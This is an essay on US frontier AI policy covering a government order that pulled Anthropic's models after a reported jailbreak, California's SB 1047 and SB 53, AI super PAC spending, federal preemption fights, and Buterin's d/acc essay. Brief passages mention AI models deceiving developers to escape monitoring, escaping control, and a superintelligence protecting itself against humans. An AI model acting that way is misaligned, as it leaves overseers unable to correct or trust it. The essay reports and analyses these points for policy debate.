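Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos for general use, a week after the signing. The government responded three days after the launch, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials had already tried to persuade Anthropic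 to pause the release. Amazon had apparently reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and officials worried that it might give anyone access to Fable's hacking skills.

Export controls exist to keep sensitive goods and technology from foreigners, and they don't easily fit access to a chatbot, according to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog. The government could in principle have put the models on its list of controlled items. But in May 2025, Trump's Commerce Department had rescinded the Biden rule that created the relevant category and would have given the administration's order a firmer basis.

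Anthropic got its models back on July 1. Officials had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, so on June 26 the company released it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news". The administration approved a wide release on July 8.

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that although no single step created a licence, the government now decides what standards a strong model has to meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Participation is officially voluntary, but every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by the legal site Lawfare, that the administration still hadn't published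 its framework four months after the order, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether companies could still share them with foreign governments. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies may see the details.

Conner doesn't object to all such power, and thinks the June 12 order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He worries that with secrecy, a president could give the Republican Party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats, or hold up one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Conner wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

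### Who changed position in June

*What Should Be Done* (2026), a post on the site of Ball's think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, described the voluntary order as involuntary licensing and complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to get approval. This criticism was consistent with what Ball and Kevin Frazier had proposed in May, because their plan was for developers to share models with the government voluntarily before release. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*, feared that their plan would create a choke point.

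Neither Andreessen nor Sacks seems to have taken a prominent public stand on the June 12 order, though they may have argued about it in private. The administration that Sacks still advises had imposed something very like the advance approval he opposes. Accelerationists had fought much milder bills more loudly.

PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported that parts of an industry that had bet heavily on Trump now yearned for Biden-style regulation. But they wanted predictable rules for their businesses, and their opinion of the danger from AI may not have changed.

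Safety advocates were divided. Transformer, a publication sympathetic to AI safety, noted that the government had done roughly what many safety advocates had long wanted, but called the system "the worst version" of licensing because officials had acted after the release, without agreed tests or thresholds, and against a company they were already fighting. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3* (2026), Mowshowitz thought the jailbreak didn't prove the threat that officials claimed, though he also criticised Anthropic's handling of the politics.

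People who want AI development to stop were happier. In *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, the podcaster Liron Shapira wrote, "I see AI getting paused - I feel good about it". He thought the government had behaved "like a clown show", but that the precedent mattered far more than its reasons. Holly Elmore, the PauseAI US leader who had called Besiroglu a traitor, also supported the crackdown, in Shapira's *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers*.

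Shapira's argument is consistent with wanting a pause, but its weakness is that the order did less than a pause would. The order removed two models from sale for less than three weeks, and the administration hoped to use the time to strengthen its own computer defences. This showed that a government can stop the sale of a product, but a pause would also have to stop companies from training the next model, and there is no sign that the order required this.

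The administration made the biggest reversal. It had promised never to require licences and was soon deciding when companies could release their best models. The safety camp was partly responsible, since Anthropic's warning about Mythos began the process. But officials were reacting to a specific danger from hackers and didn't adopt the safety camp's wider fears. The accelerationists inside the administration appear to have lost the argument without being persuaded.

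### Verdon on Anthropic and the state

Guillaume Verdon, the e/acc founder, gave an interview to the physicist Steve Hsu soon after Anthropic withdrew the models. In the interview, which the podcast Manifold released in July, he said governments are "the last people I want in charge of AI", because companies with bad ideas go bankrupt while bad governments are hard to get rid of. He wants a constitutional right to own computing power, modelled on the Second Amendment's right to bear arms, so that no central authority can control what people think.

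Yet he mostly blamed Anthropic for the government's order against it. He said the company had trained a model for cyberattacks and become so obsessed with bad outcomes that it brought one about: "they kind of did this to themselves". He described himself as aligned with the Trump administration and called its AI policy good so far because it leaned towards deregulation.

Verdon explains the conflict in a way that fits his principles. He thinks the worst danger is a large gap in AI capabilities between one group and everybody else. He says Anthropic created the problem by getting so far ahead, because a single powerful system attracts people who want to seize it. He argued that the conflict would never have happened if OpenAI and xAI had had models as strong as Mythos. He also thinks Amodei is a good person who doesn't realise how dishonest other people can be.

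The events of the next two weeks count against that last claim. When OpenAI had a strong new model ready, officials restricted its release too, so having a second leading company did not prevent government restrictions. His case for open-weight models holds up better, since officials cannot recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Many safety advocates fear these models mainly for the same reason.

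Verdon's views had moved a little. He said he used to want no centralisation at all but now thinks some balance is important, with a few broad decisions made at the top, as when a central bank sets an interest rate. He could imagine "some regulation for AI", but he thought no current proposal had the right scope and that it was best to have no regulation for now. He said he had come to the conference, which was full of people worried about AI, hoping for a "synthesis" with them. He was friendlier than in 2023 but offered no policy that both sides could support.

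### What the alliance left behind

The support for Anthropic's lawsuit is the most solid result of the two episodes. Competitors and conservative experts who liked Trump's AI policy took the same side in court as a safety-minded company, which qualifies as joint action, the third grade. Most of them probably risked little. The companies were protecting themselves from the same treatment, a motive they would have had even if the safety camp had never existed. Ball risked more, since he was attacking an administration in which he had influence, but he was defending property rights and limited government, as he always had. Sun's post also linked to an open letter for technology workers, though she doubted that the Pentagon would care about it.

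The coalition had united around Anthropic's right to refuse one contract. In June the question was whether the state may keep a dangerous model off the market, and the coalition's members had never agreed on that. Ball's colleagues didn't want a licensing system, Transformer wanted a better one, and Elmore was glad to have any government crackdown.

Even so, the two sides could have made a joint proposal. The Foundation for American Innovation and Transformer both complained that officials had acted without known standards, and Conner's safeguards would address much of that complaint. Accelerationists could support public criteria, a time limit and a right of appeal as limits on the government, while safety advocates could support them as the beginnings of a proper law. But prominent accelerationists and safety advocates don't seem to have jointly endorsed such a plan in the months after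 Anthropic's models returned.

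## Fear of concentrated power in the fight over California's AI bills

In 2024, well before the government restricted anyone's models, an opponent and a supporter of strict AI rules wrote a joint proposal. It grew out of a quarrel over a California bill. Each side had accused the other of helping a few companies gain too much power.

### What SB 1047 would have done

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047 to prevent AI catastrophes. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million and took 10²⁶ computing operations to train. It also covered modified versions if a third party had spent $10 million or more on the changes.

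Developers of these models would have had to test them before release, send their safety plans to the state attorney general and keep the ability to switch off any model they directly controlled. If such a model caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have held the developer liable, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill would also have created a state Board of Frontier Models.

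Supporters thought the danger came from companies that answer to nobody. Wiener wanted "oversight of massive corporations that are making critical decisions", as he put it in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill*. He also told KQED that people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and that the question was whether large AI models would make this easier.

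Opponents, including Andreessen's firm, thought the bill would itself concentrate power. Large companies can afford lawyers and testing teams, so the rules would protect them from smaller competitors. They also feared for open-weight models, which let people use AI without a large company's permission. Companies would have a good reason not to publish these models if they might be held responsible for what strangers do with them.

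The argument about small competitors was weak. A start-up that spent less than $100 million on training a model had no duties under the bill, and Google, Meta and OpenAI, which supposedly stood to gain, all opposed it. The argument about open models was better. The duty to switch off a model didn't extend to copies that other people had downloaded, but Meta could still have decided not to release a future model openly for fear of liability. That would have hurt small companies that build on Meta's free models, even though the rule didn't apply to them.

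The supporters' argument also had a gap, because SB 1047 would have made companies accountable for catastrophes but would not have limited the dominance of a company that passed every safety test.

### The veto

The legislature passed the bill overwhelmingly, Michigan Public (2024) reported, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he accepted that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that the state might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. But he argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, the bill could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that it ignored how people use a model and applied strict standards "to even the most basic functions".

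Newsom adopted neither side's argument about concentrated power. His point about small models works against the bill's accelerationist opponents. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, the obvious remedy is to regulate small developers too, which defenders of start-ups and open models most wanted to avoid.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, answered the complaint about uses. He argued that if the state lets companies build dangerous systems and then restricts what people may do with them, it has no way to enforce the restrictions on users, let alone on the systems themselves. This argument is persuasive for a model that can help make a weapon, but less so for ordinary harms, such as an employer's unfair hiring software, where the state knows whom to sue.

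Wiener said the veto left the companies with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", according to Legal Dive.

### Buterin's view of the bill

In January 2025, Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin returned to SB 1047 in *d/acc* (vitalik.eth, 2025), an essay about defensive acceleration, his proposal to speed up protective technologies in particular. He thought opponents had exaggerated the bill's threat to open source. The bill's cost threshold was so high that even Llama 3, Meta's main open model at the time, probably fell below it.

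He had come to see a larger problem, that the bill was "overfitted to the present-day situation". DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model about as good as the best then available, had cost only $6 million to train, roughly a seventeenth of the bill's threshold. In newer models such as OpenAI's o1, spending was also moving from training to inference, the computing a model does each time someone uses it. A rule based on training costs would therefore miss more and more of the models it was meant to cover.

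The threshold was high enough to spare open models, but that also means it would have missed DeepSeek v3. People who mainly fear monopoly will be pleased that a strong model can be so cheap, but those more worried about catastrophe will want a lower threshold, which would threaten open models again.

Buterin also thought militaries were the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligence, and that governments would exempt their own militaries from any safety law. He suggested liability rules and a way to pause AI hardware instead.

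### What Ball and Kokotajlo proposed

Dean Ball, who later worked in the White House, had opposed SB 1047 while at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked on governance and alignment at OpenAI, and later led the *AI 2027* forecast. He expects AI to end in catastrophe by default. The two talked privately and found that they agreed about much more than the bill. On October 15, 2024, about two weeks after the veto, they published a joint article in TIME, *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development*.

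Ball and Kokotajlo argue that the leading companies have largely stopped publishing their best research, so the public can't sensibly decide whether to regulate AI. They say a company might build a system that could change the world with only its own staff and perhaps a few senior officials knowing. They call this "a power imbalance that is fundamentally inconsistent with our republican form of government". They fear concentrated power in both the state, which accelerationists distrust, and the companies, which safety advocates distrust.

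They make four proposals, any of which could be a law or a voluntary commitment:

1. Capabilities. When a leading lab first sees that a model has a major new capability, as defined in the lab's own safety plan, it should tell the public. It wouldn't have to explain how it got there, and a government institute could make the announcement without naming the lab.
2. Goals. Labs should publish the goals and principles they train a model to follow, as OpenAI does in its "model spec" and Anthropic in its constitution. Users could then tell whether odd behaviour was intentional, and outsiders could find mistakes in the document.
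3. Safety cases. Labs should publish their reasons for thinking that a model will do what they intend, or at least won't cause a catastrophe. They could redact secrets, and no regulator would have to approve the document.
4. Whistleblowers. The law should protect employees who report violations or extreme risks, starting from the text of SB 1047, which both men thought had ended up "reasonably close to the ideal".

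### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, another of Wiener's bills, on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) contains the full text, which can be compared with the four proposals.

| Proposal | Nearest rule in SB 53 | What the law leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Announce major new capabilities when a lab first sees them | A public report when a company releases a model, and confidential summaries to a state office about risks from models in internal use | Public notice before release |
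| Publish a model's goals and principles | A list of the model's intended uses and any restrictions | A model spec or constitution |
| Publish safety cases | A published plan for managing catastrophic risk, and summaries of each new model's risk assessments | A full argument that the particular model is safe |
| Protect whistleblowers | A ban on retaliation, and an anonymous internal channel at large companies | The new protections for employees whose jobs don't involve serious safety risks |

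The last two match fairly well. As the article suggested, companies may redact trade secrets and don't need approval before release. SB 53 also goes further in places. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and must warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone may be about to die or be seriously injured. Large developers must follow their own published plans or face a fine of up to $1 million per violation. That fine is a weak deterrent, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company the law counts as large.

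The first proposal dealt most directly with concentrated power, and the law mostly leaves it out. A company could build a far stronger model, use it in-house for a year and report the catastrophic risks only in summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law keeps those summaries out of public records. Only companies and a few officials would know about the system, which is close to the situation Ball and Kokotajlo wanted to prevent.

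SB 53 also does not count the concentration of power as a harm. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without real human oversight, or escaping control. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so Buterin's complaint about military exemptions applies to SB 53 too.

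The law addresses some of the objections to SB 1047. It drops that bill's dollar threshold and its requirement that developers be able to switch models off. It penalises companies for failing to publish, report or follow their plans, without adding liability for the disaster itself. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This resembles the proposal in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) to regulate large developers instead of particular models or uses.

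SB 53 still relies on the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not inference, and a model trained with as little computing power as DeepSeek v3 would fall below it. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, which partly answers Buterin, though the legislature can ignore the advice. The law also provides for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, to give researchers access to the kind of hardware that large companies mostly own. CalCompute would do more to spread power than any other part of SB 53, but it takes effect only if lawmakers fund it.

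### Whether the article influenced the law

Nothing in SB 53 shows that it did. The law's findings credit a working group that Newsom set up and its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2025). They don't name Ball or Kokotajlo. The California Legislature lists three advocacy groups as the bill's sponsors: Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project.

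The resemblance also has simpler explanations. Wiener had just lost a bill that included liability, and a weaker one without it was the natural next attempt. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the same change in several states, partly in response to the fight over SB 1047, with New York's RAISE Act and a Michigan bill also requiring developers to publish their safety plans. Anthropic argued for publishing such plans in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* counts Ball and Kokotajlo among a growing coalition for transparency that included Yoshua Bengio. Ball and Kokotajlo may have made the idea more respectable on both sides, but many other people were also arguing for it.

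The working group is a better-documented case of an opponent helping to shape the law. Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, one of its three leaders, had publicly opposed SB 1047 because she thought it would harm open-source developers and academic research. Li isn't an accelerationist in any strong sense, though. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* gives the votes as 29–8 in the Senate and 45–7 in the Assembly, so the transparency approach had wide support by then.

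Still, the article is a joint proposal, and most cases from these years produced less. Each man accepted something many of his allies would not have. Ball endorsed new legal duties for AI companies, and Kokotajlo put his name to a plan under which no official could stop a dangerous model. But Ball is not e/acc, so his agreement with Kokotajlo is little evidence of what Verdon or Andreessen would accept.

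### The election money

In August 2025, about a month before Newsom signed SB 53, a group of investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. These are political committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

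A rival network, Public First, followed a few months later to support stronger safeguards. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a connected nonprofit on the condition that the money not be spent on elections.

Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built up a huge fund, punished hostile candidates and rewarded friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York state legislator and co-author of the RAISE Act, who was running for Congress in Manhattan. By Sledge's count, the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race alone. Stan's figures for that race are slightly higher.

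| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: over $8.1 million against Alex Bores. Public First: about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules: $612,000 against her in the general election | Buckhout lost |
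| Colorado 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |

The first two rows use Stan's figures. The others come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, which puts AI spending for Graham lower, at nearly $4.1 million.

Bores lost the New York race, as accelerationists wanted, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had therefore spent $8 million to replace one likely supporter of regulation with another. The spending may still have frightened other legislators, which was part of the plan, though Bores thought it "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Public First put more money into the race than Leading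 the Future did, but its preferred candidate lost.

After that primary, both networks became more cautious. Shortly before the November election, Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where it could back winners without affecting the results. Bot Mutiny, citing Sledge's article, reports that the network had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

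Almost everybody who spent money got poor results. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes part of the Democrats' success to anger about data centres. On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Graham's opponent had called her "Data Center Darline". Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. According to Stan, Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end, which it can spend on future races.

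Colorado was a success for Public First, but the group probably didn't decide the race. The winner, Manny Rutinel, also had $977,000 of primary support from a group funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen, in a year when Democrats were winning difficult seats across the country. A few lost races also don't show that voters rejected accelerationism, because people can hate a data centre near their house without having an opinion about frontier models.

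Both networks undermine their own side's warnings about concentrated power. Andreessen condemns "regulatory capture", but he and his partner gave $50 million to help choose the people who will write the rules for their investments. Public First is backed by Anthropic, which those rules would govern. Chris Hyams, a board member of Guardrails Alliance, points out in *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) that the loudest advocates of speed have "direct financial ties" to AI's growth. Anthropic has such ties too, though it spends to support rules that would bind it.

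### The push to override state laws

Leading the Future's main demand is a national rulebook, which would undo much of what California and New York had done. Accelerationists argue that fifty sets of rules burden small companies most, so federal override of state laws (preemption) is a defence against monopoly. That argument works for state laws that cover every business using AI, but hardly for SB 53, whose main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

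After the Senate's 99–1 vote in July 2025, supporters tried to attach an override of state AI laws to a defence bill that Congress had to pass. The House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said that December that the bill "wasn’t the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Nine days later, Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge those laws in court.

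The White House also resisted a Republican state legislator's bill that had the same computing threshold and $1 million cap on fines as SB 53. The Next Web (2026) reported that the legislator said defending states' rights was especially important while a fellow Republican was in power, to show that the principle wasn't partisan.

In a March 2026 framework, the White House asked Congress to override state laws on developers' liability. Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026) reports that the framework would also shield developers from lawsuits. The proposal is hard to reconcile with Sacks's later preference for product liability.

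In June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, circulated a compromise draft that would set federal rules for frontier AI and override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft, the Great American AI Act, was broader than the state laws in some ways and narrower in others. For example, the draft counted some safety incidents even if nobody was harmed, but left out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

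In principle, both camps could accept this bargain, since safety advocates would get national rules and accelerationists would be rid of the state ones. But many safety advocates thought they would be giving up too much. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its sweeping override of state laws made it worse than nothing as written. For people who expect superintelligence within a few years, a three-year ban on state action could cover the whole period in which regulation would matter.

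Obernolte and his colleagues introduced a new version, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It would set uniform national standards requiring risk plans, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

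Congress had still not overridden the state laws in early December 2026. Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, neither the revised bill nor the two other major frontier AI proposals would override stronger state laws. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the change, though a federal standard has become more likely.

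### Why two people could agree while the networks fought

People who disagree about the danger can both support disclosure because each side expects the facts to help it. Published evidence should keep legislators from passing foolish laws if Ball is right that early regulation does more harm than good, and it should alarm the public in time if Kokotajlo is right about catastrophe.

This also makes the agreement fragile, because it covers only the period before the evidence arrives. Anthropic's warning about Mythos was roughly the kind of disclosure the first proposal recommends, and it soon led to the dispute over whether the government could take such a model off the market. Safety advocates may also want far more openness than Ball offered. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, treats transparency as part of a deal between the United States and China, and considers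 who should get real-time access to data centres.

Leading the Future and Public First had less room to compromise than Ball and Kokotajlo, who needed only each other's consent to publish an article. Only one candidate can win a seat, so when one network's spending succeeds, the other loses. The networks' donors also have businesses that the rules would affect.

Leading the Future objected to states making the rules and to what somebody like Bores, the RAISE Act's co-author, might propose next. The networks' fight wasn't really about whether companies should disclose anything. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on publishing safety plans, which the RAISE Act requires, yet Leading the Future spent more on defeating Bores than on any other candidate.

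Party loyalty made agreement even harder. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, supported the FRONTIER Act, a bill with a Democratic co-sponsor, calling it "a serious step forward" in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduces. But the group also paid for an advertisement in Kansas to help keep Democrats out of the Senate. The advertisement warned that Democrats such as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate AI "for their benefit".

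## Vitalik Buterin's proposal for defensive acceleration

Almost a year before Ball and Kokotajlo published their joint article, Vitalik Buterin proposed a position called d/acc that he hoped people in both camps could hold. He described it in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), which he posted on November 27, 2023, the month after Andreessen's manifesto and ten days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman. The "d" stands mainly for "defensive", but Buterin also uses it to mean "decentralised", "democratic" or "differential".

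### The argument of the 2023 essay

Buterin starts from the benefits of technology, which he considers enormous. On a chart of life expectancy over the past century, the world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward show up as dips, but the overall rise is far larger than any dip. He concludes that delaying technology by even ten years would do immense harm. He also agrees with e/acc that American regulators are much too slow to approve drugs.

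Buterin disagrees with Andreessen about what has driven progress. The ozone layer is recovering because governments agreed to protect it. Solar panels became cheap because decades of concern about the climate led governments and companies to pay for the research. He thinks people had to choose these directions, and that the pursuit of profit alone wouldn't have led to them.

He then makes an exception for AI. He argues that most new technologies resemble the printing press, which many people opposed but which turned out well, while AI may belong to a much rarer class of events, such as humans surpassing monkeys. A superintelligence with almost any goal would seek resources and try to protect itself, and humans would be an obstacle to both. Nobody knows how to give it a lasting concern for people. In 2023 Buterin put the chance of extinction or a similarly terrible outcome at around 10%, and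 the next year he told 80,000 Hours that he had lowered it to 8 or 9%.

Buterin also thinks survival might not be enough. When he asked people to name a future with superintelligence that they would want to live in, by far the most common answer was the Culture, the civilization in Iain Banks's novels. Its humans live long, comfortable lives, but its machines make all the important decisions, so Buterin considers the humans pets. He expects competition to push the real world the same way, because a society that insists on human control would lose to one that lets machines decide.

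Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, thought this was too hasty. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023), he pointed out that chess computers have long been far better than people, yet people still run chess and hold the world championship. But people keep these roles because the organisers can exclude computers from the tournament, and it is much harder to keep a faster company out of a market or a faster army out of a war.

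AI could also make a dictatorship permanent. Rulers have always had limited attention and needed soldiers willing to obey, but AI can watch everyone and robots don't refuse orders. OpenAI was serving over a hundred million customers with 500 employees, and Buterin feared that similar tools would let a political elite of 500 control a whole country.

For this reason he rejects some safety advocates' plan to let a single international consortium build the most powerful AI. He thinks the consortium would become a world government in practice. He saw a smaller, then-recent example of concentrated power at OpenAI, where a few directors had made a huge decision based on secret information and refused to explain it. In *My techno-optimism* he complains that too many people plan to give a small group "extreme and opaque power" and hope for the best. His alternative is to make people harder to attack,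 so that their safety depends less on who is in charge.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin divides defensive technology into four kinds. One of them, physical defence, includes missile shields, but he thinks sturdy infrastructure is more underrated, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains. His example is Starlink, the satellite internet service that helped keep Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion.

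Biological defence means making pandemics easy to stop without lockdowns or mandates. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a windfall of Shiba Inu cryptocurrency in 2021, pays for research on far-UVC, a type of ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air in a room. So this work was under way two years before Buterin named it d/acc.

Cyber defence deals with attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is, such as the theft of cryptocurrency from somebody's wallet. One tool is the zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical method of proving a statement without revealing anything else. A voter with a digital passport could use one to prove that she is a citizen, and not posing as several, without revealing who she is.

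Information defence deals with cases where people disagree about who is attacking, as they usually do with misinformation. Buterin likes Community Notes, the system on Twitter (now X) that favours corrections that users across the political spectrum approve.

Buterin admits that he is stretching the word "defence" to fit some of his proposal, and that some technologies can be used for both defence and attack. Cybersecurity has the hardest cases. A model like Anthropic's Mythos can find security holes for people who want to fix them or for people who want to break in, so whether it is defensive depends largely on who gets it first.

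### Why easy defence might favour free societies

Buterin argues that freedom does better in places that are easy to defend. Switzerland leaves much power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he thinks its mountains helped it survive European politics. The stateless peoples of Zomia, in the highlands of Southeast Asia, also owed much of their independence to difficult terrain. He considers the open Eurasian steppe the opposite case.

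Buterin's explanation, which is more persuasive than his argument from geography, is that groups without a central authority are fairly good at rewarding things they like but bad at dealing with harm. He learned this while advising Gitcoin Grants, a scheme in which Ethereum users direct money to projects they value. He suggested letting users also pay to take money away from a project, and lots of people hated the idea. Decisions about whom to penalise are so unpleasant that even democratic organisations often leave them to a small board. Good defences make fewer of these decisions necessary. If vaccines arrive quickly, nobody has to go after people who spread a disease, and if computers are secure, governments have less reason to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers.

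Making defence easier helps ordinary people only if they control it. Castles made defence easier, but they protected feudal lords. Buterin acknowledged this problem in a January 2025 essay, saying that he wanted defence like Switzerland's and not like a medieval lord's. This is one reason he wants open-source vaccines that local laboratories can make themselves.

### The older idea behind d/acc

Effective altruists already knew most of this as differential technology development, and Buterin himself calls d/acc a rebranding of that idea. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues note in *Differential technology development preprint on the concept* that Nick Bostrom described it in his book *Superintelligence*. Their Oxford working paper, *Differential technology development*, proposes influencing the order in which technologies arrive, so that people can use some to reduce the risks from others. The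 main precedent is clean energy, which governments have deliberately pushed ahead of its dirtier competitors.

The practice may be very old. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, describes the Mohists, a school of ancient Chinese philosophers who taught threatened cities how to defend themselves, hoping to make wars of aggression impractical. The Mohists also favoured an authoritarian social order, so people who promote defence don't necessarily care about freedom.

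Buterin adds an insistence on freedom and democracy to the older idea. His 2023 essay is nearly all about speeding up protective technologies, whereas the older idea also calls for slowing down dangerous ones. Buterin thought AI developers were hearing "you should just stop" from the safety camp, while e/acc told them they were already heroes. He wanted to give them something useful and profitable to build. The focus on speeding up protective technologies made d/acc much more attractive to accelerationists, because slowing things down was the part they objected to.

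Nielsen noticed that Buterin hadn't explained who would pay. Safety is often a public good: people benefit from it whether or not they paid, so markets supply too little of it. Buterin's 2025 essay offers a partial answer called "deep funding," an ingenious way to divide up a fund, though someone still has to provide the money. Jurors compare a small random sample of projects in pairs, and competing AI models estimate the value of all the rest. The mix of models that best matches the jurors' comparisons determines how the money is divided.

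### Nine polls on monopoly and delay

While writing the 2023 essay, Buterin asked his followers on three platforms whether they would rather give one group a ten-year monopoly on highly advanced AI or delay it for everyone by ten years. On each platform, he ran separate polls with a corporation, a government and a multinational body as the monopolist. A majority preferred the delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

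Buterin acknowledges that each poll was small. The respondents were also self-selected, and people who follow the creator of Ethereum probably distrust central authority more than most. The same people may have voted on several platforms, so the nine matching results are weaker evidence than they seem. Still, the respondents chose a ten-year delay over a monopoly, which is surprising for an audience of technology enthusiasts.

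The safety blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected to the choice the polls offered. In *AI 40 a vision from Vitalik* (Mowshowitz, 2023), he argued that a delay only postpones the problem. After ten years, either nobody builds the technology, one group builds it first, or many groups race to build it. The polls left out the race, which most accelerationists would pick.

Buterin took the results to mean that people resisted AI licensing because they expected it to leave a few companies in control. He wondered whether they might prefer an outright ban on research into extremely advanced AI, perhaps with an exception for medicine, if the law also required developers to publish the models they could still build. He raised this only as a question, but such a ban would go much further than SB 1047, which his admirers seem to have overlooked.

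### The trouble with many superintelligences

Accelerationists would prevent monopoly by letting so many people build powerful AIs that no AI can dominate the others. Verdon relies on this idea when he argues that the worst danger is a large gap in capabilities. Buterin calls this approach "polytheistic AI" and doubts that the balance would last.

Buterin's doubts come partly from Ethereum, which has tried to stop any one program from running more than half the network. The share of the leading program, Prysm, fell from over 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. Many ordinary markets become monopolies if nobody intervenes.

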